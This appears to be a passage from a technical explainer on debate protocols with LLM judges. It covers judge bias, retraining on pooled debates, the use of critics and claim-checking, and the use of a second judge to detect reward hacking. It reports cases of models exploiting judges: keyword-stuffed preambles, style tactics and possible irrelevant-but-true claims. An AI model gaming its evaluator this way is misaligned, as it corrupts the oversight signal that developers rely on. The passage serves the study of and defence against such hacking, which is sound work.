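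The known answers also have to be right. Elasky and colleagues used language models to review 1,140 tasks from the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, and the review flagged at least one problem in 57% of them. One task asks for a series that includes both its start and end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test expects nine. A judge that correctly accepts a ten-entry solution would be marked wrong.

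At each check, the developer records how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, which styles the winning arguments use, and how often each style appears in correct and in wrong arguments. With 200 questions and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is between 5 and 6 points, so a single drop of 3 points is weak evidence that the judge has gotten worse.

| What the developer sees | What it indicates |
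|---|---|
| On arguments written before training, the judge does worse when the correct answer is the confident one | Overcorrection, unless confidence really went with wrong answers |
| Approval rises, accuracy does not, and the favored style spreads mainly among wrong answers | Adaptation that has become judge hacking |
| The favored style spreads among correct and wrong answers alike, and accuracy keeps pace | Adaptation that has done no harm so far |
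| Confident correct answers lose more often in fresh debates | Could be either |
| Arguments become shorter or more hedged, with no change in accuracy | Could be either, or ordinary drift |

Debaters who confidently defend correct answers may be losing because the judge penalizes confidence, or because their opponents have found a new tactic. The developer can check which by saving debates from before training and having both the original and the debiased judge decide old and new debates on the same questions. If the debiased judge does worse than the original on the old debates, it overcorrects. If the two do equally well on the old debates but the debiased judge does worse on the new ones, the debaters have adapted to it. If both judges do worse on the new debates than on the old ones, the debaters may have found a tactic that works on either judge, or they may just have become better at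 defending wrong answers.

To retest a frozen judge, the developer has to build new pairs from current arguments, because the judge's verdicts on the pairs from the original four-cell test can change only by chance.

Style tracking should cover stock phrases as well as tone and length. In another case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimizer exploited a judge that gave extra credit for certain keywords. It changed the prompt so that every explanation began with the same keyword-filled preamble, and scores rose although the preamble added nothing.

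How fast a judge gets worse may matter more than its score at any one check. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why a rebuttal could make up for their weakened judge, whose correlation with the truth started lower than the standard judge's but declined at a similar rate.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns from debate. The result can't be used to predict how much damage to expect in a particular run.

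### Weakening or rebalancing the correction

If a judge overcorrects because of its prompt, the easiest response is to weaken the instruction, because the developer can test the change on saved debates. Elasky and colleagues tried something similar by adding four rules to a judge's prompt. The judge had to work through an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, call an answer wrong only after finding an input on which it failed, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt.

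They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives acceptances and rejections equal importance:

macro-F1 = ½ [ 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) ]

TP and TN are correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN are false acceptances and rejections. If 61% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

Removing the four rules raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 0.661 to 0.746 when it saw only the proposer's answer and from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy, but hardly changed its score in debates. Removing them lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in debates from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because this judge then returned more verdicts in an unreadable format. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for each judge.

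Elasky and colleagues think the rules had led Qwen3.5-35B to reject correct answers. In one debate, it rejected a working program for supposedly overwriting the last item of a list, although the line above prevented that. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the judge saw only the answer, false rejections made up 4.7% of its verdicts and false acceptances 17.0%. Eliminating every false rejection would have raised its score only to about 0.71. The judge must also have accepted fewer wrong answers, perhaps because two of the deleted rules favored acceptance. The rules concern suspicion in general, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about overcorrecting for style.

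If the judge learned its distrust in training, the developer can rebalance the training pairs. For the judge in the invented example, this means adding pairs in which the confident answer is correct. Rebalancing requires new labeled arguments and another training run. The developer then has to test every cue again, because training against one bias can change others.

### Changing the rules of the debate

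The developer can leave the judge unchanged and instead limit both debaters equally, for example to the same length and plain formatting. This needs no labels and leaves less style for the judge to react to. However, some good arguments won't fit, as with the word limits that Kenton and colleagues placed on critics. In a proposer-critic debate, equal limits also favor the critic, because the proposer has to present a whole solution.

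A rebuttal lets a debater expose a bluff or a feigned doubt. Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals helped their weakened judge during training, but found no advantage with the standard judge. Rebuttals also made no measurable difference when Elasky and colleagues used untrained debaters and wanted only a verdict. On the three model pairings where debate helped most, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. For the largest Qwen models, a debate cost about 5.9 cents with rebuttals and 2.1 cents without. A developer could reasonably leave rebuttals out of an occasional audit but test them in training, where they also affect what debaters learn.

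### Retraining the judge on current debates

Retraining deals with adaptation most directly, because the judge learns from the arguments debaters now produce. But it can also lead the judge and debaters to keep adapting to each other. Suppose that correct arguments are confident half the time throughout, while debaters with wrong answers use the current judge's preferred style 90% of the time. The judge initially favors hedged arguments, so 90% of wrong arguments are hedged. When only one of the two arguments is confident, the odds that it is correct are 9 to 1 (0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1).

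A judge retrained on these debates learns to trust confidence. Debaters with wrong answers then switch to confident wording, the odds become 1 to 9, and the next retraining teaches the judge to distrust confidence again. Because debaters adapt after each retraining, the rule a judge learns from one round misleads it in the next.

Training the judge on both rounds together breaks the cycle in this example. The confident argument is correct in half of the mixed pairs across the two rounds, so the judge learns to ignore confidence, and debaters gain nothing by changing style.

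*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment without debate in which pooling also worked best. Each of four rounds collected preferences between answers, trained a scoring model on them, and trained a language model to earn high scores. Pooling the preferences from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Gains shrank after three rounds, and the language model still exploited the scoring model to some extent after four. The language model had only 410 million parameters, and a larger model supplied the preferences in place of people.

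Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the language model from its original state in each round was safest. Models that were trained further from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early exploitation. A developer who retrains a judge may therefore need to reset the debaters too, which means repeating much of their training.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) compared updated and frozen judges directly, though again without debate. One model wrote difficult tasks, another answered them, and a separate judge scored the answers. On tasks with checkable requirements, the answering model's final average score was 54.38 with an updated judge and 52.72 with a frozen one. On open-ended tasks, the scores were 20.81 and 16.37. The two versions improved together for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge leveled off. Automatic graders scored the open-ended answers, so some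 of the larger gain on those tasks could come from style.

Chu and colleagues trained their judge without known answers. They assumed that a model trained to answer tasks would give better answers than one trained to write tasks, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks would be better than one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8's comparisons of the answers matched the first assumption in 88% of pairs at the start and about 66% later. They matched the second in only 21% of pairs at the start and between 70% and 80% in later rounds. Many of the early labels based on these assumptions were therefore probably wrong, but updating the judge still helped.

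The case for freezing the judge is that retraining it changes the reward while the model is learning. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a changing reward makes it harder to tell which behavior earned the reward and can destabilize training, but does not test the claim. Retraining may also only hide the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and the model it scores may converge on a form of exploitation that is harder to notice. The estimator that Guan and Hou retrained after every round suggests that regular updates may not be enough.

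On balance, the evidence favors occasional retraining on pooled debates over either extreme, but none of these studies tested a debate judge that had first been debiased against rhetoric. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which uses debate to detect scam videos, offers a useful way to prepare the training data. It splits the training videos in half, trains a debater on each half, and has each debater argue about the other half, so the judge doesn't learn from unusually polished arguments about videos the debater has already seen. It also mixes in debates written by a teacher model and, for a quarter of the videos, examples with no debate, so that the judge also learns to assess the evidence itself.

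### Having the judge check the claims

A judge that checks debaters' claims has less need to rely on style. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone, and the judge treated the critique as something to verify.

They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds three pairings on mathematics. The middle three columns show the judge's macro-F1, and the last shows the change in plain accuracy from consultancy to debate, with its 95% interval.

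| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
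| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |

The gains in the first three rows are large, although the simpler judge prompt roughly halves the macro-F1 gain for Qwen on code, from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The two null results on code are consistent with gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favor debate, because consultancy makes judges accept more answers. Accuracy also rose on every pairing that Elasky and colleagues count as a success, which addresses most of this objection.

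The mathematics results look weaker when compared with the answer-only results. The gpt-oss judge did better in debate than in consultancy, but it did just as well when it saw only the answer. Debate avoided the harm of one-sided advocacy but added nothing further. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did better without debate. A developer should therefore compare debate with showing the judge only the answer, as well as with consultancy.

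On the two code pairings without gains, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying answers, or slightly worse. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B went from 61–67% to 25–53%. The three judges that gained on code and logic verified in at least 78% of cases in every format. (Claude Opus classified these transcripts, and Elasky and colleagues hadn't yet compared its labels with a person's.)

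In one debate, the critic named an input, 0, for which the program printed 4 instead of 1. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence. In another debate, a critic told the Qwen3.5-35B judge that a program for building trees accepted impossible requests. The judge worked out the smallest possible total for a tree with three nodes, tried a request for a smaller total, and rejected the program.

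The two conditions held together or failed together on all five original pairings, so these results can't show which one matters more. The judges may also have done less independent checking than it seemed. Where debate helped, their scores came within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if they had copied the critic. In the post, Elasky and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concede that the judge was probably mostly accepting the critic's answers without checking them, although critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions.

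They recommend an audit on a small labeled sample before using debate, to see whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge alone and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If the critic has no advantage, a stronger judge may be a better use of money. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model raised the judge's score on the answer alone from 0.661 to 0.801 and cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

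### When a few checks make the judge worse

Letting a judge check only a few claims can backfire. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters could read a description of the continent, but the judge could only ask another model whether the description supported a particular claim. They debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates.

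A 70-billion-parameter judge chose the wrong answer in 1.9% of debates with no checks, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rates were 18.6%, 21.4%, 26.1% and 23.0%, respectively, although some of these smaller changes could be due to chance. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but that is too few debates to show that it did better than with no checks.

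The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading answers about true claims. For example, it sent the checking model a query about whether one side had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the checking model returned "no" instead of "not addressed". The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the debater defending the wrong answer, then accepted that debater's conclusion.

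These debaters had not trained against the judge. If they did, they might learn to fill their arguments with true claims that are easy to check but don't affect the answer. A developer can reduce this risk by having the judge first name the claim its decision depends on, then check it, and by having the judge treat missing evidence differently from contradicting evidence. Each check also requires another model call. Because the judge may give thousands of verdicts during training, a developer may be able to run only a few checks for each one, and checking that few did harm here.

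### When no answers are known

Without known answers, the developer can still measure which style a judge favors. The method is to show it each pair of arguments in both wordings and count how often it picks the confident one:

gap = 2 × (share of verdicts for the confident argument) − 1

In the invented example, the original judge picks the confident argument 64% of the time and the debiased judge 41.5%, which gives the same gaps as before, +28 and −17 points. But without labels, the developer can't tell how large the gap should be or whether the judge is getting better at recognizing correct answers.

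The developer can test the judge by inserting a false step into an argument. The altered argument is worse than the original, even if nobody knows the answer to the question. A judge that stops preferring the original has become worse at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones debaters learn to hide, so passing this test is only weak evidence that the judge can catch hidden errors.

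The developer can also do a trial training run on similar questions with known answers, and use the results to choose the judge's instruction and the length of training. This works only if debaters adapt in a similar way on both sets of questions. If the developer can't be confident of that, a protocol that keeps accuracy steady is safer than one that reaches a higher peak accuracy.

During the real run, a second, stronger judge that doesn't set the rewards can expose some reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every model eventually earned nearly the highest possible score from the judge it trained against. Scores from a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, revealed severe reward hacking in the models trained against judges that didn't reason before scoring. Models trained against judges that did reason earned rising scores from gpt-oss-120b,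 with a sharp increase after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. That increase could come from better answers or from a tactic that works on both judges.

If the training judge's approval keeps rising while the second judge's falls, the developer should stop training and return to the debaters saved before the judges diverged. Experts should mainly review debates where the judges disagree or where swapping the wording changes the verdict. They should also review a random sample of the rest, since two judges can agree and both be wrong.
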